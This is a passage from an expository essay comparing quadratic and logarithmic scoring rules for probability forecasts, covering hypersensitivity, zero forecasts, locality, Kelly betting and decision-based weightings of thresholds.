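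McCutcheon also has a counterexample that avoids extreme probabilities. Events A and B are independent, with true probabilities of 1/4 and 1/2. The first forecaster gives A a probability of 1/2, and the second gives B a probability of 1/4. Their errors mirror each other, so each has a quadratic regret of 1/16. Each forecaster then also gives the correct probability for the other event, and both are then scored on the four joint outcomes (both events, A only, B only, neither).

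| Forecast | Both | A only | B only | Neither | Expected quadratic loss, doubled version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 48/64 |
| Second forecaster | 1/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 9/16 | 49/64 |
| True probabilities | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 44/64 |

The two forecasters had equal quadratic regret, but after each added a correct, independent forecast, the second's was higher. Their logarithmic regret stays at 0.131 nats for the first and 0.144 for the second, because a correct independent forecast adds nothing to it. McCutcheon concludes that quadratic regret is a poor measure of gratuitous error.

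The defender's best reply is to score the two events separately and add the results, which keeps the forecasters level. But then the ranking depends on how someone divides the question. In McCutcheon's example of rain in New York and Tokyo, one forecaster says 1/2 for each city, the other says 1/3 and 4/5, and it rains in both. The second forecaster wins if the scores are added city by city, but the first wins if the four joint outcomes are scored. Scoring every proposition that can be built from the joint outcomes doesn't help, because *The only symmetric inaccuracy measure is the Brier score* shows that this only multiplies the joint score by a constant, which is 4 when there are four outcomes.

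### Hypersensitivity

Selten's first charge against the logarithmic rule is that it reacts too strongly to differences between very small probabilities. He called a rule hypersensitive if, for every distance ε > 0 and every amount M > 0, there are two probability distributions that

- give every outcome a positive probability,
- lie within a distance ε of each other, and
- produce a regret of at least M when one is the truth and the other is the forecast.

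The logarithmic rule is hypersensitive by this definition. In Sason's sequence of examples, where the forecast is t × e^(−1/t), the gap vanishes while the regret approaches 1 nat. Changing the exponent to −K/t raises that limit to K, which can be set above any M. The quadratic rule can't be hypersensitive, because its regret is the squared distance itself.

Selten argued that this matters because theorists seldom have good grounds for choosing between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰, and under the logarithmic rule that choice can determine which theory scores better. McCutcheon's reply starts with a coin toss that has a third possible result, "other", for cases such as the coin landing on its edge. In this example, the true probability of "other" is 10⁻⁵.

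| Forecast for "other" | Logarithmic regret (nats) | Logarithmic loss if "other" happens (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 11.5 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0001 | 23.0 |
| 10⁻⁵⁰ | 0.001 | 115 |
| 10^(−1,000,000,000) | about 23,000 | about 2.3 billion |

A forecast that is too low by a factor of 100,000 adds almost nothing to the expected logarithmic penalty, because the event is so rare. Even when the true probability is 1%, the forecast must be near 10⁻⁴⁶ for the regret to reach one nat, as in Sason's example. McCutcheon grants that a forecast like the one in the last row receives a dramatic penalty, and thinks that it deserves one.

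Other forecasts involve many small probabilities, none of them exceptional. A knockout tournament with 64 competitors can unfold in 2⁶³ ways, and the most likely may have a probability of only about 2⁻³⁰. Here McCutcheon denies that the small numbers are arbitrary, since a forecaster can judge each match in turn and multiply the probabilities.

These replies answer the formal objection better than the practical one. Suppose two theories agree on everything except the probability of a rare choice by the subjects, which one puts at 10⁻⁵ and the other at 10⁻¹⁰, and that the first is right. In an experiment with 1,000 choices, there is a 99% chance that the rare one never occurs, and the wrong theory then finishes ahead by 0.01 nats. If it occurs once, the wrong theory falls behind by about 11.5 nats. That is more than the total regret from saying 60% instead of 70% on 500 forecasts, so one subject's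 choice could outweigh a long record of better ordinary predictions.

Whether this is a fault depends on how the theorists arrived at the two small probabilities. If both had reasons for them, the second theory should lose, because the event was 100,000 times more likely under the first. If both were guessing, Selten is right that a guess has settled the comparison. The theories' quadratic scores for the same event differ by only 0.00002, so the comparison depends on their ordinary predictions instead. An engineer comparing estimates of the risk of a dam failure would object that the quadratic rule makes too little of the difference, since risks of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰ require different dam designs.

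### A forecast of zero

Selten's second criticism concerns forecasts that assign zero probability to a possible outcome. If that outcome has any real probability, the expected logarithmic loss is infinite, however good the rest of the forecast is. A theory that assigns zero to a one-in-a-billion event and is right about everything else gets the same expected score as a theory that assigns zero to something that happens nine times in ten. Selten objected that this makes a wrong zero an "unforgivable sin", even for an extremely improbable event.

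Shuford, Albert and Massengill, who proved one of the main theorems in favour of the logarithmic rule in 1966, had the same worry. They were thinking of examinations in which students assign probabilities to the answers, and asked how anyone could give a student a score of minus infinity.

McCutcheon thinks the logarithmic rule's infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that happens is fair. A forecaster who considers an event practically impossible can give it a probability of one in a trillion, and if it happens, the loss is about 40 bits, or 28 nats. A forecaster who says zero, and means it, should accept any number of bets against the event. She would keep losing them, and might sooner conclude that she was hallucinating than that the event was real.

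This works for a person's own beliefs, since a sensible person can avoid zeros. It works less well for the theories Selten had in mind. A theory of a game may imply that no rational player ever chooses a certain move, and one subject who presses the wrong key would then give it an infinite loss, however well it predicted everyone else. The theorist can add a small allowance for mistakes, or the scorer can clip the forecasts, but someone has to pick the size of the adjustment, and Selten's complaint about arbitrary small numbers applies again. The quadratic rule needs no adjustment. Its weakness is that it barely distinguishes a wrong 0% from a wrong 1%, with losses of 1 and 0.98.

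### Joyce's pill

Philosophers use scoring rules to measure how far a person's degrees of belief, or credences, are from the truth. Joyce's main contribution to this debate is an argument for convexity, the requirement that a compromise midway between two different sets of credences has a lower loss than the average of the two. (This is convexity of the loss in the report, for a fixed outcome. The generating function of every proper rule is convex, but the loss need not be.)

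Joyce imagines an urn with nine white balls and one black one. Someone has a credence of 10% that the next ball will be black. The ball drawn is black, but she hasn't seen it. Suppose she could take a pill that would move her credence up or down by one percentage point, and was as likely to take her away from the truth as towards it. Joyce thinks that a good measure of accuracy should count the pill as harmful on average.

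| Rule | Loss at 10% | Average loss at 9% and 11% | Effect of the pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.8100 | 0.8101 | harmful |
| Logarithmic | 2.3026 | 2.3076 | harmful |
| Spherical | 0.8896 | 0.8895 | helpful |

The argument counts against the spherical rule but doesn't favor the quadratic rule over the logarithmic one. Joyce notes that the logarithmic score is also convex. McCutcheon agrees that the pill is harmful but corrects the example so that the taker's credence in white also changes, keeping her two credences at a total of 100%. He also calculates that someone who took the pill before each of 10,000 draws would end up ahead of someone who never took it about 4.8% of the time under either rule.

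The two rules separate only with three or more outcomes. Take credences of (70%, 10%, 20%) and (70%, 20%, 10%), whose midpoint is (70%, 15%, 15%), and let the first outcome happen. The doubled quadratic loss is 0.14 for each of the originals and 0.135 for the midpoint. The logarithmic loss is 0.357 for all three, because it is local and depends only on the 70%. Strict convexity fails, since the midpoint is no better. (Joyce's own version of the logarithmic score adds up a separate loss for every proposition, including the false ones, and so remains convex.)

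McCutcheon answers that a pill which shuffles credence between the second and third outcomes carries no risk when the first is true. Joyce objected to random movement towards or away from the truth, and this pill causes neither. The reply is convincing about the pill, so a defender of the quadratic rule would need a separate reason for caring how credence is spread among outcomes that did not happen. Joyce treats convexity as an optional constraint, partly because a strictly proper rule already gives the believer reason to refuse the pill, judging by her own credences.

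### Later defences

Philosophers had a special reason to look for a single correct rule. A well-known argument for making credences obey the laws of probability is that any credences that don't are less accurate than some alternative, whatever happens. Aaron Bronfman objected that the better alternative may differ from one rule to another, so that no single change is an improvement under all of them. Joyce replies that this problem goes away if one rule is correct in each context, and he recommends the Brier score when only accuracy matters. He praises its neutrality and the way it splits into a measure of calibration and a measure of how well credences sort true propositions from false ones. The second reason is weak, because the average loss under any strictly proper rule splits in the same way.

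Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2009) went further in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism I*, describing three dilemmas that can face someone who tries to minimize the inaccuracy of her beliefs and proving that only quadratic measures avoid all three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* lists a 2010 characterization by D'Agostino and Sinigaglia that also singles out the Brier score. Pettigrew argued for the claim again in 2016, and *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* compares his argument with a rival proposal. The approach is still influential enough that Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, take minimizing the Brier score as its fundamental norm before they criticize it.

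The quadratic measure conflicts, however, with Jeffrey conditionalization, a standard method of revising beliefs. Suppose a detective gives the butler a 50% chance of being the culprit, the cook 10% and the gardener 40%. The butler and the cook work indoors, and new evidence lowers the chance that the culprit worked indoors from 60% to 30%, without favouring either of them over the other. Jeffrey conditionalization keeps the ratio between them and gives 25% and 5%. If the detective instead chooses the credences that fit the new 30% and have the lowest expected quadratic loss by her old probabilities, she has to minimize the squared distance from those probabilities. She therefore takes equal amounts from both suspects until the cook has nothing left, then takes the rest from the butler. The butler ends up at 30% and the cook at zero, although nothing in the evidence singled out the cook.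 Minimizing expected logarithmic loss gives the same 25% and 5% as Jeffrey conditionalization.

In *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Accuracy and Updating*, Levinstein (2012) calls the quadratic method of revision irrational and rejects quadratic measures for that reason. Leitgeb and Pettigrew had themselves found that quadratic measures conflict with Jeffrey conditionalization and, as McCutcheon reads them, would rather give up the latter.

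## The case for the logarithmic rule

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic rule in 1952, two years after Brier's paper, in *Rational Decisions* (reprinted in 1992). He was addressing a problem in business, where an adviser who tells a firm to adopt a new invention takes the blame if it fails, and so may prefer safe advice that is worse for the firm. According to *Good Thinking* (2025), a reader's notes on Good's collected papers, Good's remedy was for the adviser to state probabilities and for the firm to make the decision and take responsibility for it.

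The firm must then give the adviser a reason to state his real probabilities. Noarov (2025) restates the scheme with a company that pays an expert for rain forecasts under a strictly proper rule. Good chose the logarithmic rule, but the quadratic rule would also reward the expert for honest forecasts. McCutcheon, who thinks the logarithmic rule is probably "the only serious contender", therefore starts from what the score measures.

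### Information still to be learned

One player thinks of a number from 1 to 1,024, and the other tries to find it with yes-or-no questions. Asking whether the number is above 512 halves the possibilities whatever the answer, so the guesser's probability for the true number doubles. Each doubling is one bit of information. The guesser can find the number with ten such questions, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

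A guesser looking for a number from 1 to 1024 takes a risk by first asking "Is it above 256?" The answer "no" has a probability of 1/4 and quadruples her probability for the true number, a gain of 2 bits. The answer "yes" multiplies it by only 4/3, a gain of 0.415 bits. The average gain is 0.811 bits, less than the 1 bit guaranteed by a question that splits the numbers in half. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the bits gained and the bits left to learn always add up to 10. After a "yes", for example, 768 numbers remain, which leaves 9.585 bits to learn, and 0.415 + 9.585 = 10.

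McCutcheon applies the same count to a weather forecast. Once the forecaster knows the outcome, her probability for it rises to 1. If she had forecast a 50% chance of rain, that probability doubles, and she learns 1 bit whether it rains or not. If she had forecast a 25% chance, she learns 2 bits from rain and 0.415 bits from a dry day. These figures are her logarithmic losses in base 2. Each loss is the amount she still had to learn about the outcome, so a low loss means she already knew most of it.

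Additivity makes the logarithmic loss easier to calculate. If a forecaster judges the 64-player knockout tournament round by round, her logarithmic loss for the whole tournament is the sum of her losses on the 63 matches. To calculate her quadratic loss for the whole tournament, the scorer needs her probability for each of the 2⁶³ possible results. Adding her quadratic losses on the individual matches would be a different scoring rule.

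One objection to the information argument is that bits may be worth nothing to the person using the forecast. John Kelly raised a version of it in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). He complained that fellow engineers had designed radar detectors to maximize the rate of information, although the only theorem that gave this rate a meaning was about encoded messages, which radar doesn't have. He called the practice unjustified without further analysis. His own analysis translates bits into a gambler's winnings, and it supports the information argument better than the guessing game does.

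### Why three outcomes single out the logarithm

A local rule scores a forecast using only the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. In 1966 Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved that, with three or more outcomes, the logarithmic rule is the only smooth rule that is both local and proper, apart from rescaling. McCutcheon gives a short proof.

Let the loss be f(x), where x is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. If the true probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃ and the reports are q₁, q₂ and q₃, the expected loss is

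p₁ f(q₁) + p₂ f(q₂) + p₃ f(q₃)

Start from the honest report and move a tiny amount ε from outcome 2 to outcome 1, leaving outcome 3 alone. The expected loss changes by ε[p₁ f′(p₁) − p₂ f′(p₂)]. Under a proper rule, a move in either direction must not lower the expected loss, so the bracket is zero:

p₁ f′(p₁) = p₂ f′(p₂)

Because the third outcome takes up whatever is left, p₁ and p₂ can be any two positive numbers that add up to less than 1. Now pair any two probabilities, x and z, with the same very small y. The equation gives x f′(x) = y f′(y) = z f′(z), so x f′(x) has the same value everywhere. Call that value −k. Then f′(x) = −k/x, and if a correct forecast of 100% costs nothing,

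f(x) = −k ln x

The logarithmic rule is proper for any number of outcomes. Its regret is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), and because ln x ≤ x − 1, this sum is at least the sum of pᵢ − qᵢ, which is zero. McCutcheon also shows that the theorem holds even if f isn't smooth, as long as f falls as x rises.

The theorem matters only if a score should be local. Bickel (2010), in *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education*, defends locality with the example of an exam in which students assign probabilities to four possible answers. Suppose one student gives 40% to the right answer and 60% to a single wrong one, and another gives 27% to the right answer and splits the rest evenly among the other three. The doubled quadratic loss is 0.72 for the first and 0.71 for the second, so the student who put less on the right answer gets the better mark, which can't happen under a local rule. Bickel also appeals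 to the likelihood principle, which says that only the probability of what was observed should count in statistical inference.

One objection to a local rule is that it ignores how wrong each wrong answer is. One may come from a slip in arithmetic and another from a basic misunderstanding. Bickel replies that an instructor would have to rank the wrong answers by how wrong they are, which is hard to do in a classroom. He grants that the ranking is straightforward for quantities with a natural order, such as the closing price of a stock index. The objection holds for these quantities, but it doesn't favor the quadratic rule, which treats all the wrong outcomes alike and only rewards spreading probability evenly among them.

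### A die that nobody rolled

McCutcheon has a second argument for locality. Someone tosses a coin that may be biased. If it lands heads, the experiment ends. If it lands tails, she rolls a die that may also be biased and notes whether it shows a six. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 70%, but they disagree about the die. A third forecaster, Clara, also gives heads 70% and thinks the die is fair.

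| Forecaster | Chance of a six if the die is rolled | Heads | Tails, six | Tails, no six | Doubled quadratic loss after heads | Logarithmic loss after heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | 1/3 | 70% | 10% | 20% | 0.140 | 0.357 |
| Beatrice | 1/2 | 70% | 15% | 15% | 0.135 | 0.357 |
| Clara | 1/6 | 70% | 5% | 25% | 0.155 | 0.357 |

If the coin lands heads, the quadratic rule scores Beatrice above Amy, although they differ only in their beliefs about a die that nobody rolled. Clara finishes last, even if the die is fair and she was therefore right about it. After heads, the quadratic rule always gives the best score to whoever is closest to fifty-fifty about the die.

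A defender of the quadratic rule can point out that Clara does better than Beatrice on average. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time and the die is fair, Clara's expected loss over all three outcomes is 0.445, against 0.465 for Beatrice, because Clara recovers the difference when the coin lands tails. This shows that Clara has no reason to misreport, but it doesn't address Amy's complaint about how she was graded once the coin had landed.

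A better reply is to score the coin and the die separately, and to score the die only if someone rolls it. All three forecasters then tie after heads, and the combined rule is still proper. But the scorer has to choose how to divide the experiment, and under the quadratic rule different divisions can produce different rankings, as they did for the forecasts of rain in New York and Tokyo. Logarithmic losses add up to the same total however the scorer divides the experiment.

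The same property appears in betting markets that pay each trader according to how much she improves the market's score. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, considers a bet on one event given another, such as a die landing on six given that a coin lands tails. Only the logarithmic rule lets a trader make this bet without also changing the market's probability of tails.

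### Yes-or-no forecasts

Neither argument applies to forecasts with two outcomes, which are what most of the dispute is about. The probability of one outcome fixes the probability of the other, so every rule is local. The proof also needs p₁ and p₂ to vary freely, but with two outcomes p₂ is always 1 − p₁, so the equation only ties the slope of f at p to its slope at 1 − p. The quadratic rule meets that condition, since p × 2(1 − p) is the same at p and at 1 − p.

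Many stranger rules also meet the requirements. McCutcheon gives one that adds 3 to the quadratic loss if the forecast gave the actual outcome a probability below 1/3, and 1 if that probability was between 1/3 and 2/3. The rule is strictly proper even though its loss jumps at both points. Locality therefore isn't enough to choose between the quadratic and logarithmic rules for scoring a forecast of rain.

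For continuous quantities such as tomorrow's temperature, the theorem depends on how strictly one reads "local". A forecast is then a density, a curve whose height shows how probable each value is relative to the others. If the loss may use only the height of the curve at the observed temperature, the logarithmic rule is again the only proper one. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, let the loss also depend on the curve's slope and higher derivatives at that point. They find proper rules of every even order and none of odd order, where the order is the highest derivative used. One of order 2, which Hyvärinen introduced in 2005, has the loss

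q″/q − ½(q′/q)²

where q is the height of the density. Multiplying q by a constant leaves this loss unchanged, so a statistician can use it without knowing the constant that makes the density add up to 1, which is often hard to compute. A defender who says that only what happened should count has to explain why the shape of the forecast immediately around it should not.

### Which forecaster to trust

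The argument from likelihood does apply to yes-or-no events. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability each morning, knowing what happened on all the earlier days. Multiplying the probabilities she gave to the actual outcomes yields the probability she gave to the whole record. Her total logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of that product. For two forecasters, A and B,

(B's total loss) − (A's total loss) = ln [ (probability of the record under A) / (probability of the record under B) ]

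The ratio in the brackets is the Bayes factor. If an observer treats A and B as rival hypotheses, she should multiply her odds on A over B by this factor. A lead of 2.3 nats for A multiplies those odds by about ten.

Only the logarithmic rule has total losses that always agree with the likelihoods, even for yes-or-no events, if both outcomes use the same loss function f. Suppose one forecaster gives probabilities x and y to two outcomes that occurred, and another gives xy and 1. Both gave the pair of outcomes probability xy, so their total losses must be equal: f(x) + f(y) = f(xy) + f(1). With f(1) = 0, the only decreasing functions that satisfy this equation are positive multiples of −ln x. Winkler reached a similar conclusion in 1969. A payoff can encourage an assessor to report honestly or help someone evaluate her, and only a logarithmic payoff makes the two uses compatible.

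A lead in total quadratic loss has no fixed meaning as evidence. In both of these records A leads by the same quadratic margin.

| 100 events | A always says | B always says | A's quadratic lead | A's logarithmic lead | Bayes factor for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 happen | 70% | 60% | 1.00 | 2.16 | 8.7 |
| 1 happens | 1% | 11% | 1.00 | 8.14 | about 3,400 |

The two rules can also rank forecasters differently, as they did for reports of 94% and 85% when the true probability was 90%. If 90 of 100 such events happen, the forecaster who always said 94% has the lower total quadratic loss, but the outcomes are 1.1 times as probable under the forecasts of 85%.

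The Bayes factor directly indicates which forecaster to trust only if one of the two has the right probabilities. A referee made a related point to McCutcheon, that no evidence can confirm a forecast if the observer already knows it can't match the true chances. McCutcheon answered that a score depends only on the forecast and the outcome, so a scoring method that is justified when both forecasts might be right also applies when they can't be. That is a reason to use one formula everywhere, but the Bayes factor means less when both forecasters are wrong. In that case, the forecaster with the smaller average KL divergence from the truth gets the better total in the long run. A factor of 3,400 shows that A's probabilities fit the record far better than B's, but A may still be a poor forecaster.

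Selten accepted the connection with likelihood but rejected the rule because of its hypersensitivity. The likelihood argument makes that feature harder to avoid, because if a forecaster gave zero probability to an event that happened, her whole record has zero probability, and no later success can restore her odds. Bickel defends this outcome with Cromwell's rule, the Bayesian maxim that nobody should give zero probability to anything possible, since no evidence could then raise that probability. In his courses, a student who gives zero to a correct answer must drop the class or fail it, though students may choose in advance a small number, such as 0.001, to replace any zeros they write.

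### The bettor's growth rate

Kelly asked what information is worth to someone who can bet on it. He imagined a gambler who gets early but unreliable baseball results over a private wire and can still bet at even money. The gambler maximizes his expected capital by staking all of it on every game, but with probability 1 he eventually goes broke. If he instead stakes a fixed fraction each time, each win multiplies his capital by one factor and each loss by another. The logarithm of his capital is then a sum, and its average growth per game converges to a definite rate over many games.

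In the general case, the gambler divides his whole capital among the possible outcomes. He puts a fraction aᵢ on outcome i, and a winning dollar returns αᵢ dollars, including the stake. If the true probabilities are pᵢ, his growth rate is

Σ pᵢ ln(αᵢ aᵢ) = Σ pᵢ ln αᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln aᵢ

The odds appear only in the first sum, which he can't influence. The second is minus the expected logarithmic loss of a forecast a, so it is highest when aᵢ = pᵢ. He should divide his money in proportion to the probabilities and, as Kelly remarked with some surprise, ignore the posted odds. A gambler who believes qᵢ instead will stake qᵢ, and his growth rate falls by

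Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ − Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

This is the KL divergence, the regret under the logarithmic rule.

For example, suppose an event has a 70% chance, bets on it pay even money, and it happens in exactly 70 of 100 rounds. If a gambler stakes 70% of his capital on the event and 30% against it each round, his capital grows by 0.082 nats a round and ends at about 3,700 times its starting value. If he believes the chance is 90% and stakes 90% on the event and 10% against it, his capital shrinks by 0.071 nats a round and ends at less than a thousandth of its starting value. The two rates differ by 0.154 nats, which is the KL divergence already found for a report of 90% when the true chance is 70%. A gambler who stakes everything on the event loses all his capital the first time it fails to happen, which corresponds to the infinite loss for a wrong forecast of 100%.

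The result assumes that the gambler can reinvest his winnings and bet any amount, and that there are many independent rounds. It also assumes that the track takes no cut, which lets him hold money back by placing bets that cancel out. Kelly compared his gambler only with others who stake fixed fractions, and left open whether a changing strategy could do better.

Some errors can cost the gambler nothing once we drop the assumption that the track takes no cut. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning and the track returns only $1.80 for each dollar bet on the winner. By Kelly's conditions, the gambler should bet only if he puts one side's chance above 1/1.8, or 55.6%. Any belief between 44.4% and 55.6% therefore leads him to keep his money, just as knowing the true chance would.

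In a sharper example from Kelly himself, a gambler's wife allows him one dollar a week to bet, and he can't reinvest what he wins. He should then put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. At even money, he makes the same bet whether he believes his chance of winning is 70% or 90%, so confusing the two makes no difference. An error matters only if it puts his estimate on the wrong side of 50%.

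A defender of the logarithmic rule can reply that Kelly's result doesn't depend on how the gambler values money or risk. The logarithm appears because repeated gains multiply. That makes the logarithmic rule the right one for an investor whose returns compound, and Kelly thought the theory might extend to other economic situations where people reinvest. Kelly's result gives no reason to use the rule for a farmer deciding each night whether to cover her crops, if a mistake costs the same every time.

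### One bound for many losses

Painsky and Wornell have an argument for forecasters who don't know how others will use or grade their forecasts. They consider every binary loss that is strictly proper, smooth and convex in the report, and that charges nothing for a forecast of certainty that proves correct. (A further technical condition keeps the loss from growing too fast near 0 and 1.) For each such loss, they prove that

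regret ≤ C × KL divergence

where C can be any number above half of that loss's curvature at 50%. If someone rescales all the losses to have a curvature of 2 at that point, as with the quadratic rule, then none of the regrets can exceed the logarithmic regret in nats.

The reason lies in the curvature. When the event does not happen, the loss has a slope of q G″(q) at the report q. Convexity means that this slope never falls as q rises, so for any q below one half,

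q G″(q) ≤ ½ G″(½)

Dividing by q, and then by 1 − q, which is less than 1, gives

G″(q) ≤ ½ G″(½) × 1/(q(1 − q))

The last factor is the logarithmic curvature. The loss when the event happens gives the same bound for q above one half. Near 0 or 1, the curvature of a convex loss is therefore at most a constant multiple of the logarithmic curvature. Regret adds up curvature between the true probability and the reported one, so the bound applies to regret too.

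As with the quadratic rule, low logarithmic regret guarantees low regret under the others, but not the reverse. The guarantee also requires the loss to be convex. *On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function* (Painsky and Wornell, 2018), an earlier conference version, lists the loss used in boosting, a machine-learning method, among its examples. That loss is 2√((1 − q)/q) when the event happens, which is not convex for q above 75%, and the bound fails for it. For example, if the true probability is 1% and the report is one in a million, the logarithmic regret is 0.082 and the boosting regret is about 19.6.

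The bound can be very loose, because a single constant has to cover every loss with a given curvature at 50%. For the quadratic rule, the theorem gives KL ≥ (p − q)², which is half as strong as Pinsker's inequality. The bound is much looser near 0% and 100%. For the report of 0.1% when the truth is 1%, the theorem's limit on the quadratic regret is over 170 times the actual regret. A forecaster who tries to keep her quadratic regret small by reducing her logarithmic regret may spend most of her effort on rare events that hardly affect the quadratic regret.

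Painsky and Wornell also tried the approach on 33,134 Australian rain forecasts from three days in April 2016. Rain fell after some forecasts of 0%, so the original forecasts had an infinite average logarithmic loss. The researchers adjusted the forecasts with a two-parameter formula, which they had fitted to January's data by minimizing logarithmic loss.

| Forecasts | Wrong calls at a 35% threshold | Quadratic loss | Logarithmic loss |
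|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.98% | 0.0676 | infinite |
| Revised | 9.01% | 0.0675 | 0.234 |

The revision removed the infinite loss and left the other two scores almost unchanged. This is good evidence that removing zeros can have little effect on other scores. It is less informative about the theorem, which limits the regret from a forecast but doesn't guarantee that minimizing logarithmic loss will find the best forecast under another loss. When the forecasting method can't match the true probabilities, these goals can conflict, and someone who knows which loss matters to her can do better by minimizing it directly.

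## The case for choosing a rule by the decisions it serves

Someone who uses a forecast to make one particular decision already has her own way to measure loss, such as money, crops or missed trains. The third position in the debate, which starts from such cases, is that neither the quadratic nor the logarithmic rule is best in general, because each rests on assumptions about the decisions people will base on the forecasts. Levinstein (2017) defends this view for degrees of belief in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, arguing that the right measure of their accuracy depends on the choices the believer expects to face.

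Dawid and Musio show how to turn almost any decision into a scoring rule. The user takes the action that would be best if the forecast were correct, and the forecaster's penalty is the loss that results from that action. This rule is proper because, given the forecaster's beliefs, no report can lead the user to an action with a lower expected loss than an honest report does.

### From one user to a scoring rule

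In Levinstein's example, Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, she loses 1 with the umbrella and 4 without it. If it stays dry, she loses 2 with it and nothing without it. She loses at least 1 in the rain either way, so her choice depends only on the extra losses, which are 3 for a miss (no umbrella in the rain) and 2 for a false alarm (an umbrella on a dry day). If p is the chance of rain, she should take the umbrella when 3p is greater than 2(1 − p), or when p is above 2/5.

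Dividing both costs by their total, 5, turns them into 3/5 and 2/5. This keeps her decision threshold and sets aside the size of the stakes. In the same units, any user with threshold t loses

- 1 − t if the event happens and the forecast q was at or below t, so that she failed to act,
- t if the event does not happen and q was above t, so that she acted for nothing, and
- 0 otherwise.

This threshold loss is proper but not strictly proper, since Alice does the same thing whether the forecast is 45% or 95%.

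Now suppose that many people use the forecast, with different thresholds, and let w(t) be the weight on users with threshold t. If the event happens, the users who lose are those with thresholds from q upwards. If it does not, they are those with thresholds below q. The combined losses are

ℓ(1, q) = ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, from t = q to t = 1

ℓ(0, q) = ∫ t w(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = q

When a forecaster reports honestly, each user's threshold leads to the decision the forecaster believes is best for that user, so no misreport can lower any user's expected loss. The combined rule is therefore proper, and it is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has some weight, because any misreport then raises some users' expected loss.

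Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proved the converse, that essentially every proper rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted average of this kind. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) extends the result from probabilities to estimates of other quantities. For a smooth rule, the weight w(t) is the curvature, G″(t). The expected loss has slope (q − p)G″(q). When p = 1, this is −(1 − q)G″(q), which is the slope of the first integral with w = G″. When p = 0, it is qG″(q), which is the slope of the second.

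With a weight of 2 everywhere, the integrals equal the quadratic losses, (1 − q)² and q². With a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), one factor cancels in each integral, leaving the integral of 1/t from q to 1 and the integral of 1/(1 − t) from 0 to q. These equal the logarithmic losses, −ln q and −ln(1 − q).

If the true probability is p and the report is q, only users with thresholds between p and q take the wrong action. For a user with threshold t, the regret is |t − p|, the extra loss she should expect from acting on q instead of p.

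### What each rule assumes about users

The quadratic rule gives every threshold t equal weight, while the logarithmic rule gives it a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)). That is the slope of the log-odds, ln(t/(1 − t)), so the logarithmic rule's weight is spread evenly over the log-odds of the threshold.

| Users with thresholds | Quadratic weight | Logarithmic weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 0.80 | 2.20 |
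| 1% to 10% | 0.18 | 2.40 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.018 | 2.31 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.0018 | 2.30 |

Levinstein describes a situation in which the quadratic rule is exactly right. Someone offers you a bet that pays $2 if the event happens, at a price drawn at random between $0 and $2. You buy if the price is below what your forecast says the bet is worth. For a given outcome, your expected loss from relying on the forecast, averaged over the possible prices, is the quadratic loss in dollars.

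The weight combines how common a threshold is with how much is at stake there, so the logarithmic rule can describe thresholds spread as evenly as under the quadratic rule, but with different stakes. A user with threshold t then loses 1/(1 − t) from a false alarm and 1/t from a miss. A user who acts at 1% loses about 1 from a false alarm and 100 from a miss, and one who acts at 0.1% loses about 1 and 1,000. Under the quadratic rule, the first user loses 0.02 and 1.98, and the second loses 0.002 and 1.998. For thresholds well below 50%, the quadratic rule therefore fits people who have about the same amount to lose but differ in what protection costs them, while the logarithmic rule fits people whose protection costs about the same but who differ in how much they have to lose.

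Real decisions may fit neither the quadratic nor the logarithmic rule. Levinstein considers the chance that his house will burn down in the next year. The difference between 1% and 0.01% matters a great deal because it affects what he would pay for insurance, so his weights in that range resemble the logarithmic rule's. But one in a million and one in ten million are the same to him in practice, while the logarithmic rule gives that range as much weight as any other tenfold range of small probabilities. For rain, he doubts that any of his choices has a threshold at 5% or 95%, and he would put most of the weight on probabilities in the middle.

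### One flood forecast, two users

Suppose a farmer and a campsite owner both rely on a forecast that a river will flood this week. The farmer will harvest early if the chance is above 50%. Harvesting early when no flood comes costs him $5,000, and so does losing the crop to a flood. The owner will move her caravans to higher ground if the chance is above 1%. An unnecessary move costs her $100, and a flood that catches the caravans costs her $9,900. The two costs add up to $10,000 for each of them.

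| True chance | Forecast | Farmer's extra expected loss | Owner's extra expected loss | Quadratic regret | Logarithmic regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 55% | $500 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.020 |
| 2% | 0.1% | 0 | $100 | 0.00036 | 0.041 |
| 0.8% | 0.001% | 0 | 0 | 0.00006 | 0.046 |
| 60% | 95% | 0 | 0 | 0.1225 | 0.556 |

The 55% forecast does five times as much damage as the 0.1% forecast, but its quadratic regret is 28 times as large and its logarithmic regret is only half as large. At these stakes, the quadratic rule gives the owner's problem too little weight and the logarithmic rule gives it too much. The logarithmic weight at 1% is about 25 times the weight at 50%, which would suit this pair if the owner had $250,000 at stake instead of $10,000.

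The last two forecasts harm neither user, because neither user has a threshold between the forecast and the true chance. Yet the forecast of 95% has the highest regret under both rules, and the forecast of 0.001% has a higher logarithmic regret than the forecast that cost the owner $100. Those penalties make sense only if somebody else acts at a threshold such as 80% or 0.1%.

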